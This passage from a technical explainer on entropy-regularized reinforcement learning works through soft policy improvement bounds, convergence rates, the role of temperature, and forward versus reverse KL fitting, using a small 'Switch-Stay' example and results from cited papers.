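The identity holds for any new policy, including the soft-optimal policy π*, which the agent does not know. Substituting π* gives the old policy's shortfall from the optimum:

V*(s₀) − V_old(s₀) = τ/(1 − γ) · E[ KL(π_old‖B) − KL(π*‖B) ], with s drawn from d*

Here d* is the visitation distribution of π* from s₀. Dropping the second divergence can only increase the right-hand side, and an average cannot exceed the largest value, so

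V*(s₀) − V_old(s₀) ≤ τ/(1 − γ) · maxₛ KL(π_old(· | s)‖B(· | s))

*Convergence of a model-free entropy-regularized inverse reinforcement learning algorithm* leaves its bound as an average over the optimal policy's states, which is tighter than the maximum over all states. The agent cannot calculate that average without knowing π*, but it can calculate the maximum if it can check every state.

For the uniform policy in Switch-Stay, the largest divergence is 0.810, so the bound is 8.10 in both states. The amounts fit together as follows:

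| Starting state | Guaranteed gain | Actual gain | True shortfall | Bound on the shortfall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.14 | 5.47 | 6.33 | 8.10 |
| 1 | 0.81 | 7.26 | 7.72 | 8.10 |

The numbers must increase along each row, because a step cannot gain more than the shortfall and the shortfall cannot exceed the bound. In state 1, the true shortfall of 7.72 lies between the step's gain of 7.26 and the bound of 8.10. The bound is tight there because the optimal policy, starting from state 1, makes 98% of its discounted visits to state 1, where the divergence is largest. Starting from state 0, it makes only 81% of its visits to state 1. Averaging the divergence over the optimal policy's visits, instead of taking the maximum, would reduce the bounds to 6.84 for state 0 and 7.95 for state 1.

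The distance to the target therefore also bounds how far a policy is from optimal. If τ times the divergence is at most (1 − γ)ε in every state, the policy's soft value is within ε of the highest possible everywhere. For ε = 0.1, this guarantee requires τ KL to be at most 0.01 in every state when γ = 0.9, and at most 0.001 when γ = 0.99. A policy that matches its own target in every state is soft-optimal, and no other policy is optimal in every state, because the guaranteed gain is positive wherever a policy differs from its target.

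The factor 1/(1 − γ) comes from adding up discounted losses over time. The KL divergence measures what the agent loses by choosing one action badly and then continuing with the old policy. If the agent loses the same amount at every step, the discounted total is 1/(1 − γ) times as large.

### An exact formula for the shortfall

We can also use the identity in the other direction, with π* as the old policy and any policy π as the new one. The soft-optimal policy is its own target, so its divergence from the target is zero, and

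J(π*) − J(π) = τ/(1 − γ) · E[ KL(π‖π*) ], with s drawn from d_π

*Understanding the Complexity Gains of Single-Task RL with a Curriculum* (2022) credits this formula to Mei and colleagues (2020). Unlike the bound above, the formula is exact and averages over states the current policy visits. But it measures the distance to the optimal policy instead of the current target, so an agent cannot use it to check its progress.

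For the uniform policy in Switch-Stay, the divergence from π* is 0.003 in state 0 and 1.402 in state 1. The divergence in state 0 is small because the soft-optimal policy stays there with probability 0.460, close to the uniform policy's 0.5. Starting from state 0, the uniform policy makes 5.5 discounted visits to state 0 and 4.5 to state 1. Weighting the divergences by these visits gives a sum of 6.33, as before, so nearly all the shortfall in state 0 comes from behaviour in state 1.

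Some of the current target's error is in state 0, where the target stays with probability 0.750, because it is built for an agent that will go back to acting uniformly.

### How quickly the shortfall shrinks

The convergence proof in the previous section showed that a full step multiplies the largest remaining error by at most γ. *Fast Global Convergence of Natural Policy Gradient Methods with Entropy Regularization* turns this rate into a number of updates. To bring the largest error in the soft Q-function below ε, soft policy iteration needs at most about

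1/(1 − γ) · log(γ max|Q* − Q₀|/ε)

updates, where Q₀ is the soft Q-function of the initial policy. In Switch-Stay the initial error is 6.95, so for ε = 0.01 the formula allows 65 updates. The iteration actually needs three.

*On Linear Convergence of Policy Gradient Methods for Finite MDPs* (2020) obtains the same kind of geometric rate for a regularised natural policy gradient, a gradient method that accounts for how parameter changes affect the policy's probabilities. With a step size of 1/τ, the method's update is a policy iteration step under the soft Bellman optimality operator, so the same contraction argument applies.

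Partial steps converge too, provided each one makes enough progress. Suppose an update removes at least a fraction C of the divergence from the target in every state. *Elementary Analysis of Policy Gradient Methods* shows that the largest shortfall in soft value then shrinks by a factor of at most

1 − (1 − γ)C

This holds because the update gains at least Cτ KL(π_old‖B) in each state. The new value is therefore at least a weighted average of the old value, with weight 1 − C, and the best one-step value τ log Z, with weight C. The old value falls short of V* by at most its largest shortfall in any state, and τ log Z falls short by at most γ times that amount. Averaging these bounds with the same weights gives the factor above, (1 − C) + Cγ. A full step has C = 1, so its factor is γ.

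Conservative policy iteration mixes the two policies, following the target with probability C and the old policy the rest of the time. Because KL divergence is convex in its first argument, this removes at least a fraction C of the old policy's divergence from the target. With C = ½ and γ = 0.9, each update multiplies the shortfall by at most 0.95, so 90 updates are enough to guarantee a shortfall below 1% of its initial size, compared with 44 full steps. The mixture usually removes more of the divergence than this bound guarantees. From the uniform policy in Switch-Stay, a mixture with C = ½ removes 74% of the divergence in state 0 and 67% in state 1.

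Chan and colleagues left open how much the divergence must fall at each update for the policies to converge to the optimum. This gives one answer, but only a partial one, because the divergence must fall by the required fraction in every state, which a restricted policy class may not allow.

Close to the optimum, the exact shortfall formula explains why full steps speed up. After a full step, the new policy and π* are both Boltzmann policies, one built from Q_old and the other from Q*. The KL divergence between two such policies is at most half the square of the largest difference in Q/τ. Combining this with the formula gives

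new shortfall ≤ γ²/(2τ(1 − γ)) · (old shortfall)²

where both shortfalls are the largest over all states. In Switch-Stay the coefficient is 4.05. For the initial shortfall of 7.72 the squared bound is useless, since it exceeds 200, but a shortfall of 0.031 must fall to 0.004 or less at the next update.

Here is how the certificate and the true shortfall change over the first two updates:

| Policy | τ KL to its own target, state 0 | τ KL to its own target, state 1 | Bound on the shortfall | True shortfall, state 0 | True shortfall, state 1 |
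|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform | 0.144 | 0.810 | 8.10 | 6.33 | 7.72 |
| After update 1 | 0.292 | 0.041 | 2.92 | 0.85 | 0.46 |
| After update 2 | 0.013 | 0.001 | 0.13 | 0.03 | 0.01 |

The divergence in state 0 doubles after the first update, although the policy has improved greatly. The agent matched the old target exactly, but the new action values produce a new target. Staying in state 1 is now more valuable, so the target in state 0 moves from 0.750 to 0.374. A rise in divergence between updates therefore doesn't mean that the update failed, because each policy is compared with a different target, whereas the improvement identity compares the old and new policies with the same target.

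### The average uses a policy that the agent has not run

Chan and colleagues point out that applying the identity exactly requires knowing how often the new policy will visit each state, but the agent's data come from the old policy. They also note that maximising the right-hand side over all policies would give the optimal policy, since J(π_old) is a constant. Doing so would require the visitation distribution of every candidate, which is as hard as evaluating them all.

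One shortcut is to average over the old policy's states instead of the new policy's, as the trust-region surrogate does. Suppose the Switch-Stay agent starts in state 0 and follows the uniform policy, so that 45% of its discounted visits are to state 1. It can switch to one of three new policies, which all stay in state 1 with the target probability of 0.948.

| New probability of staying in state 0 | New policy's share of visits to state 1 | Gain estimated from the old policy's visits | Actual gain |
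|---|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 85% | −0.80 | 5.62 |
| 0.75 (the target) | 60% | 4.44 | 5.47 |
| 0.99 | 6% | 3.11 | −0.46 |

For the target, the estimate is too low but has the right sign, as it must for any full step.

The policy that stays with probability 0.10 has a higher soft value than the target policy from both starting states: 17.05 against 16.90 from state 0, and 19.74 against 19.69 from state 1. It moves away from the target in state 0 and loses 0.81 on each visit there, but it soon leaves for state 1, where it gains 0.81 on each visit. The target maximises the one-step gain in each state, but that gain doesn't include the effect of the update on the number of visits.

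The more dangerous policy is the one that stays with probability 0.99. Its estimated gain is 3.11, but updating to it lowers the soft return. It loses only 0.10 per visit in state 0, and in the estimate, frequent visits to state 1 more than make up for this loss. But an agent following this policy almost never reaches state 1. Trust regions are meant to rule out such updates.

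## What does the temperature change?

The temperature τ sets how sharply the Boltzmann target responds to differences in action value. It also changes the action values themselves, because the soft Q-function includes later entropy bonuses and is calculated for an agent that keeps acting randomly. The improvement theorem and the gain identity hold at any fixed τ above zero, but both apply to the soft return. The agent may collect less reward while its soft return rises, and the size of that loss depends on τ.

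### Two effects of one number

For any two actions a and b, the target satisfies

log(B(a | s)/B(b | s)) = (Q(s, a) − Q(s, b))/τ

so doubling the temperature halves the log-odds. The uniform policy in Switch-Stay isolates this effect, because its gaps between staying and switching are the same at every temperature. Raising τ from 1 to 10 lowers its target's probability of staying in state 0 from 0.750 to 0.527.

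The soft-optimal policy combines both effects:

| τ | Probability of staying in state 0 | Probability of staying in state 1 | Ordinary return from state 0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (ordinary optimum) | 0 | 1 | 17.00 |
| 0.1 | 0.001 | 1.000 | 17.00 |
| 0.5 | 0.240 | 1.000 | 16.78 |
| 1 | 0.460 | 0.985 | 15.80 |
| 2 | 0.562 | 0.852 | 11.17 |
| 5 | 0.545 | 0.650 | 6.91 |
| ∞ (uniform) | 0.5 | 0.5 | 4.50 |

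As τ increases, the probability of staying in state 0 rises from 0, passes ½ at about τ = 1.18, and later falls back. If τ only flattened the policy, this probability would rise steadily to ½. Leaving state 0 is worthwhile only if the agent then remains in state 1. At higher temperatures it leaves state 1 too often, so in state 0 the soft-optimal policy is more likely to stay, which is the wrong action.

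This affects the common shortcut of training a stochastic policy but testing it with its mean action. Haarnoja and colleagues did this, and it raised the return on Ant, a simulated four-legged robot. The equivalent in Switch-Stay is to take the most probable action in each state. At τ = 1 this recovers the optimal policy and its return of 17. At τ = 2 the agent stays in state 0 forever and earns 10, less than the 11.17 it gets by sampling its actions.

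### The limits of zero and infinite temperature

As τ falls to zero with Q fixed and finitely many actions, the target approaches the greedy policy and splits its probability equally between tied actions. The best one-step value τ log Z approaches max Q, so the soft Bellman optimality operator becomes the ordinary one. The KL divergence to the target generally grows without limit, but Chan and colleagues show that τ times the divergence settles down:

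τ KL(π‖B) → max Q − Σ π(a)Q(a)

As τ approaches 0, τ KL approaches the expected loss from not acting greedily. For the uniform policy in state 0 of Switch-Stay, τ KL is 0.144 at τ = 1, 0.481 at τ = 0.1 and 0.55 in the limit. Chan and colleagues note that a gradient step on this limit is the standard actor-critic update, which has no entropy bonus. Their formula for the limit wrongly multiplies max Q by the number of tied actions, but this does not affect which policy is best.

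As the temperature τ grows, the target approaches the uniform distribution, whatever the old policy was. A high temperature therefore does not keep an update close to the old policy. Keeping it close requires a separate penalty with its own weight, λ.

### Scaling the rewards

Multiplying every reward and the temperature τ by the same positive number c multiplies every policy's soft return by c, so the policies keep the same ranking. Multiplying the rewards alone by c therefore has the same effect on the ranking as dividing τ by c. For example, Switch-Stay with rewards ten times as large and τ = 1 has the same soft-optimal policy as the original problem with τ = 0.1. But in ordinary reinforcement learning, changing the units of reward does not change the optimal policy.

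Haarnoja and colleagues used this equivalence to drop τ from their first soft actor-critic paper and tune the reward scale instead. On Ant, when rewards were scaled too small, the policy stayed nearly uniform and failed to exploit the reward signal. When they were scaled too large, the agent learned quickly at first, then became almost deterministic and got stuck in poor solutions because it stopped exploring. The best scale differed between tasks, and it was the only setting they had to tune.

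### How much return the bonus can cost

Write H_d(π) for the discounted sum of a policy's entropies, so that its soft return is J(π) + τH_d(π), where J now stands for the ordinary return. Let π_τ be the soft-optimal policy and π* an ordinary optimal policy. Since π_τ has the highest soft return,

J(π_τ) + τH_d(π_τ) ≥ J(π*) + τH_d(π*)

With finitely many actions, entropy lies between 0 and log |A| at every step. Dropping the last term and rearranging gives

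J(π*) − J(π_τ) ≤ τH_d(π_τ) ≤ τ log |A|/(1 − γ)

The argument works from any starting state. In Switch-Stay, starting from state 0, the three quantities are:

| τ | Actual loss of return | τ × discounted entropy | Bound τ log 2/(1 − γ) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.0006 | 0.0007 | 0.69 |
| 0.5 | 0.22 | 0.36 | 3.47 |
| 1 | 1.20 | 1.95 | 6.93 |
| 2 | 5.83 | 10.36 | 13.86 |
| 5 | 10.09 | 33.42 | 34.66 |

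The middle column often gives the more useful bound, because the agent can estimate its own entropy after training. The bound in the last column falls only in proportion to τ, while the actual loss falls exponentially once τ is well below the gap between the best action and the next best. In state 0 that gap is 0.7 under the optimal policy, and the probability of the wrong action shrinks roughly as exp(−0.7/τ).

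The loss can grow with the number of bad actions, as the factor log |A| suggests. In a single choice between two actions, the loss never exceeds 0.28τ. With 1,000 actions, one good and 999 equally bad, it can reach 4.4τ, while the bound is 6.9τ.

Lowering τ never reduces the ordinary return of the soft-optimal policy. *Rationalizing Boltzmann Rationality* (Pitis, 2026) includes this standard result among the consequences of a more general theory. The soft-optimal policies at a low and a high temperature each have the highest soft return at their own temperature, and adding the two resulting inequalities shows that the high-temperature policy has at least as much entropy. The low-temperature policy can therefore have the highest soft return at the low temperature only if its ordinary return is at least as high as the other policy's. This result applies to soft-optimal policies, and the Ant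 experiment shows that a learning agent may fail to find them when τ is too low.

The same split between reward and entropy explains why a guaranteed soft improvement can reduce the ordinary return. For any update,

change in return = change in soft return − τ × change in H_d

Suppose an agent makes a single choice between two actions with rewards 1 and 0, with τ = 1, and always takes the first. The target takes the first action with probability 0.73. Moving to the target cuts the expected reward from 1 to 0.73 but raises the entropy from 0 to 0.58, so the soft value rises from 1 to 1.31. An update can raise the soft value while lowering the expected reward only if it increases H_d.

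### Why continuous actions break the bound

The derivation dropped τH_d(π*), which is safe only if entropy cannot be negative. With continuous actions, entropy can be negative, and the dropped term can be arbitrarily far below zero if π* is concentrated on a narrow enough range of actions.

Zhang, Chang and Gao (2025), in *When Maximum Entropy Misleads Policy Optimization*, give an example with actions between −1 and 1. From the first state, negative actions lead to a good state and the others to a bad state. In the good state, an action between −0.1 and 0.1 earns 1 and any other action earns −20. In the bad state, every action earns −1. At τ = 1, the soft value of the good state is log(0.2e¹) = −0.61, since the actions that earn −20 contribute almost nothing. The soft value of the bad state is log(2e⁻¹) = −0.31, which is higher. To act well in the good state, an agent must keep to a tenth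 of the range. This lowers its entropy by log 10 = 2.3 compared with acting uniformly over the whole range, which outweighs the difference of 2 in reward.

Soft actor-critic centred its policy on the actions that lead to the bad state. Part of this failure comes from its Gaussian policy, which has a single peak and so has to favour one side. The exact soft-optimal policy would still choose the good state 43% of the time, because the two soft values are close.

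In this example, the agent prefers the good state at any temperature below 2/log 10 = 0.87. But Zhang and colleagues show that for every temperature there are rewards that mislead the agent. There is also no limit to how much reward the agent can lose. If we increase the reward at stake and narrow the band of good actions accordingly, the agent prefers the bad state at the same τ.

Dividing the range into 20 equal discrete actions leaves the comparison unchanged. The entropy is log 2 in the good state and log 20 in the bad one. The finite bound then applies, but log |A| grows without limit as the divisions get finer.

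### What survives as the temperature vanishes

When there are finitely many states and actions, reducing τ towards zero removes the loss, but it also selects one optimal policy if there are several. Jhaveri and colleagues prove that the soft-optimal policies then converge to the optimal policy with the smallest discounted penalty for differing from the reference policy. For a uniform reference, this is the optimal policy with the highest discounted entropy.

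That policy need not treat tied actions equally. Suppose one of two equally good actions leads to a state with two equally good final actions, and the other leads to a state where only one of the two final actions is good. With γ = 0.9, the first action has a soft value 0.9τ log 2 higher than the second's. Forming the target divides this difference by τ, which cancels the temperature, so the agent chooses the first action with probability 0.65 however small τ becomes.

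Jhaveri and colleagues propose two temperatures to avoid this. The agent calculates action values at a temperature σ but acts on them at a higher temperature τ, and lowers both to zero so that σ/τ also goes to zero. The leftover entropy bonus in the values, which is of order σ, then disappears even after division by τ. In the limit, the agent follows the reference policy restricted to optimal actions, so with a uniform reference it chooses each tied action half the time. Before the limit, however, the policy is not soft-optimal at any temperature.

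With continuous actions, even the value of the soft-optimal policy may not approach the optimum as the temperature goes to zero. Jhaveri and colleagues consider a single choice of a number from 0 to 1, with a reward of 1 at exactly ½ and nothing elsewhere. A uniform reference policy has probability zero of picking ½, and so does every soft-optimal policy, so their return is 0 at every temperature. They note that a Gaussian policy would have probability zero of picking it too. The problem disappears if the action values are continuous and the reference policy covers the whole range. Outside finite problems, it is harder to tell whether the policies themselves converge, because small errors in Q are divided by τ, which is also going to zero.

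### Automatic temperature tuning

A fixed temperature is hard to choose because the size of the rewards differs between tasks and changes as the policy improves. *Soft Actor-Critic Algorithms and Applications* therefore asks the user for a minimum average entropy H̄ and lets the algorithm find τ. The problem becomes

maximise E[Σ r(sₜ, aₜ)] subject to E[−log π(aₜ | sₜ)] ≥ H̄ at every step t

The average is over the states the agent visits at that step. Fixing the entropy in every state would be worse, because the agent should act randomly where the best action is uncertain and more predictably where it is clear.

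The method of Lagrange multipliers attaches a price τ ≥ 0 to the constraint. For the last step this gives

min over τ, max over π: E[r(s, a) − τ log π(a | s)] − τH̄

For a given τ, the inner problem is the usual entropy-regularised one, so the temperature is the price of entropy. The derivation works backwards from the last step and allows a different price at each. The practical algorithm keeps a single τ and adjusts it by small gradient steps:

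τ ← τ − step size × (current average entropy − H̄)

τ falls when the policy is more random than required and rises when it is too predictable. If we applied a similar constraint to Switch-Stay, averaging over discounted visits from state 0, a target of 0.195 would lead to τ = 1. Multiplying the rewards by ten would then lead to τ = 10 and the same policy, so the user no longer has to adjust τ by hand to match the reward scale.

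For continuous actions, the paper sets the target entropy H̄ to minus the number of action dimensions, for example −6 for the simulated runner HalfCheetah. In one dimension, an entropy of −1 corresponds to a uniform choice over an interval of width 0.37, out of a full range of 2. The version that adjusts τ automatically performed well on all the paper's benchmarks. Without it, τ had to be tuned separately for each task. The theory behind the τ update assumes a convex problem, but training neural networks is not convex. Changing τ also changes the objective, so the improvement theorem covers only policy updates made at the same temperature.

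### An axiomatic case for the softmax

The entropy bonus conflicts with standard expected-utility theory, in which the value of a lottery is the average value of its outcomes. Under that theory, an agent that randomises between actions worth 1 and 0 should not value its position at 1.31, because the average cannot exceed 1. Pitis resolves the conflict by applying the average only to randomness in the environment. When the agent makes the choice itself, having options may add value.

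Four conditions on choices then lead to the soft equations. The ratio of two actions' probabilities must depend only on the difference in their values, and a better action must be more probable. With at least three actions, the ratio for the sum of two differences must equal the product of the ratios for each difference. Only an exponential function does this, so the policy must be proportional to exp(Q/τ) for some τ > 0.

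The other two conditions concern the value of having a set of actions to choose from. Improving an action must never lower this value, and an action's probability must depend only on how much value the agent would lose if that action were removed. Pitis shows that removing an action with probability p must then lower the value by exactly −τ log(1 − p). In the example above, the second action has probability 0.27, and removing it lowers the value by 0.31, from 1.31 to 1. Adding actions one at a time gives the full set a value of τ log Σ exp(Q/τ), which equals the expected action value plus τ times the entropy, so the entropy bonus is the value of being able to choose.

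Pitis acknowledges that the removal condition is a strong assumption and that much of the argument depends on it. The conditions are also inappropriate when actions are redundant. If we add an exact copy of the first action, the soft value rises from 1.31 to 1.86, although the agent can do nothing new. The same problem occurs in the bad state of Zhang and colleagues' example, where the bonus rewards the agent for a wide range of actions with the same result. The axioms do not determine τ either.

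### Does entropy make optimisation easier?

*On the Global Convergence Rates of Softmax Policy Gradient Methods* (Mei, Xiao and colleagues, 2020) analyses agents that follow exact gradients, so its results separate the temperature's effect on optimisation from any benefit to exploration. Each policy is a softmax of adjustable numbers, one per action. For a single choice, the gradient with respect to action a's number is π(a)(r(a) − average reward), which is tiny when the agent rarely takes a.

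Three actions worth 1, 0.9 and 0.1 illustrate the problem. Starting from probabilities of 0.05, 0.01 and 0.94, the policy is close to optimal after 100 updates. If the first two probabilities are swapped, it moves towards the second-best action and takes more than 7,000 updates to escape. Progress is slow even after that. With step sizes up to 1, the shortfall after t updates is eventually at least Δ²/(6t), where Δ is the gap between the two best actions.

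An entropy bonus keeps every probability away from zero, and the error then shrinks exponentially. In the single-choice case, each update with step size η multiplies a measure of the error by at most 1 − τη minₐ π(a). But the policy converges to the soft-optimal policy, not the optimal one. Reducing τ narrows this gap but also makes the smallest probability tiny, which brings the factor close to 1. Mei and colleagues consider using the bonus at first and then switching it off. The first stage takes on the order of exp(1/τ) updates, and exp(1/τ) is about 22,000 at τ = 0.1. They also try lowering τ gradually but obtain only partial results.

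The advantage is specific to this kind of gradient update. The entropy bonus does not improve the guaranteed rate of soft policy iteration, which is γ, the same as for ordinary policy iteration. The bonus also does not fully solve exploration because, as Mei and colleagues note, it ignores how uncertain the agent is about each action.

Haarnoja and colleagues provide some evidence from neural networks. On a simulated humanoid, five runs of soft actor-critic gave similar results, while five runs of a deterministic variant without the entropy bonus varied widely. The variant also used fixed exploration noise, so the entropy bonus was not the only difference.

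### Does entropy make policies robust?

Eysenbach and Levine (2021), in *Maximum Entropy RL (Provably) Solves Some Robust RL Problems*, show that the soft return is also a worst-case return. A version of their result for a single choice makes the role of τ clear. Suppose an adversary may replace the reward r with any r̃ for which the average of exp((r − r̃)/τ) over the actions is at most 1. The adversary can then lower one action's reward only by raising another's. The lowest expected reward it can force on a policy is

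E[r] + τH(π) − τ log |A|

The last term is a constant, so maximising the soft value also maximises this worst case. With rewards of 1 and 0 and τ = 1, the adversary can reduce the always-first policy's reward to 0.31. The Boltzmann target still earns at least 0.62, although it earns less than the always-first policy under the original reward. A higher temperature guards against larger changes to the reward.

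Robustness to changes in the environment's dynamics needs more assumptions. Eysenbach and Levine prove a lower bound on the worst-case return, but the agent must train on a pessimistic reward that involves the logarithm of the original reward and the randomness of the next state. Calculating this reward generally requires knowing the dynamics. The guarantee covers a larger set of changes when the policy has higher entropy.

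In their experiments, a simulated robot learned to insert a peg in a hole, and a search procedure then moved the hole to the worst position within a given distance. Policies trained with and without entropy both succeeded almost every time for small shifts. At 1.5 and 2 cm, only the entropy-trained policy still worked, because it had learned many routes to the hole. Neither worked for larger shifts. In another task, a robot pushed a puck, which the researchers displaced partway through each attempt. Only the policy trained with the largest entropy weight coped with larger displacements. This kind of robustness therefore comes at temperatures that may also greatly reduce ordinary return.

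### When entropy misleads

Zhang and colleagues argue that many control problems resemble their example, with a few critical states where only precise actions work. They prove that such traps can be added to any problem with continuous actions. They insert an extra state before each possible successor of a chosen state. In these extra states, some actions continue as before and the rest end the episode. By adjusting the range of each kind of action and the final reward, they can make the soft-optimal policy in the chosen state follow any distribution, while the ordinary optimal policy stays the same. The construction depends on the temperature, so it shows what can happen at a given τ but not how often real tasks behave this way.

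They therefore compared soft actor-critic with proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a successor to TRPO, on six simulated tasks. They ran PPO without an entropy bonus. PPO did better at steering a fast vehicle, flying a quadrotor and controlling a four-legged robot, while soft actor-critic did better at balancing a two-link arm, getting round a wall and hopping. In the wall task, PPO learned to approach the goal for the immediate reward, and its policy became too narrow to find a way round.

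Soft actor-critic's success at flying a quadrotor depended on how much precision the task required. It learned to fly a simplified version but always failed when it had to control all four rotor speeds. Automatic temperature tuning helped on some of the three harder tasks but never enough to match PPO.

PPO differs from soft actor-critic in many other ways, so these comparisons alone cannot show that entropy was responsible. Zhang and colleagues also trained a second critic, without entropy bonuses, on the data that soft actor-critic collected. When the vehicle was about to leave the track, the soft critic gave higher values to steering further away, while the second critic gave higher values to a small range of actions that brought it back. Modifying soft actor-critic to use the second critic wherever the two differed strongly mostly corrected the behaviour of the vehicle and the quadrotor.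 This is better evidence because the rest of the algorithm stayed the same. They do not propose the modification as a practical method, since comparing the critics across all possible actions is unrealistic when there are many action dimensions.

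## What happens when the policy cannot match the target?

When a policy cannot match the Boltzmann target exactly, minimising the reverse KL and minimising the forward KL lead to different policies. The soft improvement theorem guarantees that reducing the reverse KL, KL(π‖B), improves the policy. The forward KL, KL(B‖π), is easier to minimise in some ways, but reducing it can make the policy much worse.

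### Why the policy is only an approximation

With only a few actions, an agent can calculate the target exactly and sample from it. With continuous actions, the normalising constant Z(s) is an integral over all actions. In one dimension, the agent can approximate it by adding up exp(Q/τ) at 100 grid points. HalfCheetah has six action dimensions, so an equally fine grid would need 10¹² points for each state.

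Algorithms such as soft actor-critic avoid this by training a network that takes the state and outputs the mean and standard deviation of a Gaussian. Sampling an action from a Gaussian is fast, and the action's log-probability has a simple formula. But a Gaussian has only one peak, while exp(Q/τ) may have several, for example when a robot can pass an obstacle on either side. The target may also be lopsided, or have dependencies between action dimensions, which a separate Gaussian for each dimension cannot represent.

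### Estimating each direction

Rearranging the one-step identity gives the reverse KL in one state:

KL(π‖B) = Σ π(a)(log π(a) − Q(a)/τ) + log Z

The last term doesn't depend on the policy, so the agent can ignore Z when it calculates the gradient. The rest is an average over the policy's actions, which are easy to sample. Chan and colleagues describe two ways to estimate the gradient. The first adjusts the log-probability of each sampled action according to Q/τ − log π, usually after subtracting the state's value from Q to reduce variance. The second, which soft actor-critic uses, writes the action as the mean plus the standard deviation times random noise, and follows the slope of Q at that action.

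The forward KL is

KL(B‖π) = Σ B(a) log B(a) − Σ B(a) log π(a)

Only the second sum depends on the policy. Minimising the forward KL is like training a classifier with the target's probabilities as labels. For a softmax policy over finitely many actions, this problem is convex in the logits, while minimising the reverse KL is generally non-convex.

The difficulty is that the forward KL averages over actions drawn from B. Chan and colleagues draw n actions from the policy instead and give each one a weight

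wᵢ = (exp(Q(aᵢ)/τ)/π(aᵢ)) / Σⱼ (exp(Q(aⱼ)/τ)/π(aⱼ))

This method is called weighted importance sampling. Z cancels out of the weights, but the weights can only correct for actions that appear in the sample. If the policy almost never tries an action that the target favours, most samples won't include it. MPO also fits its policy with a forward KL, though to a different target.

### Fitting one peak to two

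If the policy can represent the target, minimizing either direction of the KL divergence gives the target itself. If it cannot, the two directions give different best fits. The forward KL becomes very large when the policy gives almost no probability to actions that the target often takes, so its best fit spreads out to cover them all. The reverse KL becomes very large when the policy often takes actions that the target almost never takes, so its best fit avoids those actions, even if this means missing a whole peak of the target.

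Suppose the target for a single continuous action has two narrow peaks, each a Gaussian with standard deviation 0.1. The one at 0.5 holds 60% of the probability and the one at −0.5 holds 40%. Three Gaussian policies compare as follows:

| Policy | Mean | Standard deviation | Reverse KL | Forward KL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| On the larger peak | 0.5 | 0.1 | 0.51 | 19.3 |
| On the smaller peak | −0.5 | 0.1 | 0.92 | 29.3 |
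| Across both peaks | 0.1 | 0.5 | 3.7 | 0.94 |

The best forward-KL fit is the broad Gaussian. Its most likely action is 0.1, where the target's density is about 3,000 times lower than at 0.5. At τ = 1, the Gaussian's soft value is 3.2 lower than that of the policy on the larger peak.

The reverse KL is lower for a policy at the larger peak, but gradient descent may not find that policy. A policy that starts near the smaller peak is near a separate local minimum of the loss, and can reach the larger peak only by passing through worse policies. So minimizing the forward KL may reliably give a poor policy, while minimizing the reverse KL may give the worse of two reasonable ones.

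### Why only the reverse KL guarantees improvement

The earlier two-action example, with Q = (1, 0) and τ = 1, shows the difference. The old policy almost always takes the first action, and the new policy takes it only 5% of the time.

| Policy | Forward KL | Reverse KL | Expected reward | Soft value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Old: (0.999999, 0.000001) | 3.13 | 0.31 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| New: (0.05, 0.95) | 1.62 | 1.06 | 0.05 | 0.25 |
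| Target: (0.73, 0.27) | 0 | 0 | 0.73 | 1.31 |

The update nearly halves the forward KL, but the soft value falls by three quarters. In every row, the soft value is 1.31 minus the reverse KL, as follows from the one-step identity.

The forward KL is high because the old policy almost never takes the second action, which the target takes 27% of the time. Each further tenfold reduction in that action's probability would add 0.62 to the forward KL, so it can grow without limit. The soft value would hardly change, because the policy already earns nearly the full reward of 1 and its entropy is already near zero.

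Chan and colleagues use this to construct a general counterexample. Their problem has one state, to which the agent always returns, and two actions with rewards of 1 and −1. They fix a new policy that usually takes the bad action, then make the old policy so close to always taking the good action that its forward KL is higher. They state the result for τ ≥ 0, but the construction needs τ > 0. At zero temperature the target never takes the bad action, so the forward KL falls only if the good action becomes more likely.

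With the numbers above, the counterexample works only if the old policy is extreme, taking the second action less than about once in 3,600 choices. An agent that estimated the forward KL from 128 sampled actions would usually not see the second action, so it would be unlikely to make this update. The example still shows that a falling forward KL is not evidence of improvement.

### How far the forward KL must fall

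A full step to the target reduces both divergences to zero, so a large enough drop in the forward KL must eventually guarantee improvement. Chan and colleagues derive a sufficient condition with three parts for finitely many actions. First, the forward KL must not rise in any state. Second, on average over the states the new policy visits, the old policy's reverse KL must be at least as large as its forward KL plus the target's entropy. Third, the forward KL remaining after the update must be below a threshold that shrinks as the action values grow relative to the temperature.

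The old policy in the counterexample fails the second requirement, with 0.31 on one side and 3.72 on the other. The requirement is easier to meet at low temperatures. If the old policy is uniform, Q is still (1, 0) and τ = 0.1, the condition holds once the update has removed 91% of the forward KL, which means the new policy must take the better action with probability at least 0.94. Yet any increase in that probability from 0.5, up to the target's 0.99995, raises the soft value.

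Chan and colleagues tested the condition on random problems with five actions. They varied the temperature and used old policies ranging from random ones to near copies of the target, with 30 random seeds for each setting. At many temperatures, the update had to remove nearly all the forward KL to satisfy the condition.

Some of this strictness comes from how the condition is written. The threshold depends on the largest absolute action value, so adding the same constant to every Q changes the threshold but not the target. The proof also works if we first centre the action values around zero, which lowers the required reduction from 91% to 62% in the example with τ = 0.1.

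They also show that the reverse KL is at most the forward KL times a factor that grows only logarithmically with the largest ratio π_new(a)/B(a). Minimising this product instead would not guarantee a lower reverse KL, because the product is only an upper bound. In the counterexample, the product falls from 3.5 to 2.5 while the reverse KL rises from 0.31 to 1.06.

### Experiments on small problems

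To test whether the difference matters when an agent learns by gradient descent, Chan and colleagues began with a task in which the agent chooses a single action between −1 and 1. The reward has two peaks, 1 at −0.5 and 1.5 at 0.5. The policy was a Gaussian passed through a tanh function, and they calculated both divergences by numerical integration at five temperatures.

The forward KL had a single local minimum and the reverse KL had two, one for each reward peak. As the temperature rose, the best mean under the forward KL moved more quickly towards zero, between the peaks. At high enough temperatures the best reverse-KL policy moved there too, because a policy covering both peaks had more entropy than a policy covering one.

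They then turned Switch-Stay into a continuous problem by treating actions up to 0 as "stay" and positive actions as "switch". They trained 1,000 policies from different starting points for 500 gradient steps at each temperature, using exact action values. Policies trained with the reverse KL learned slightly faster and ended closer to the best ordinary return, although some remained stuck at suboptimal solutions at τ = 0. The forward KL produced policies with larger standard deviations at the same temperature, and their returns were lower.

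Estimating the gradients from 10 or 500 sampled actions added noise, and the reverse-KL policies ended at a wider range of solutions than with exact integration. Even with 500 samples, some reached poor solutions that had not appeared with exact integration. Many reverse-KL policies ended far from the optimum at temperatures below 0.4, while most ended close to it at 0.4 and 1. The forward-KL results depended much less on the temperature or the number of samples, but the solution they reliably reached was still worse.

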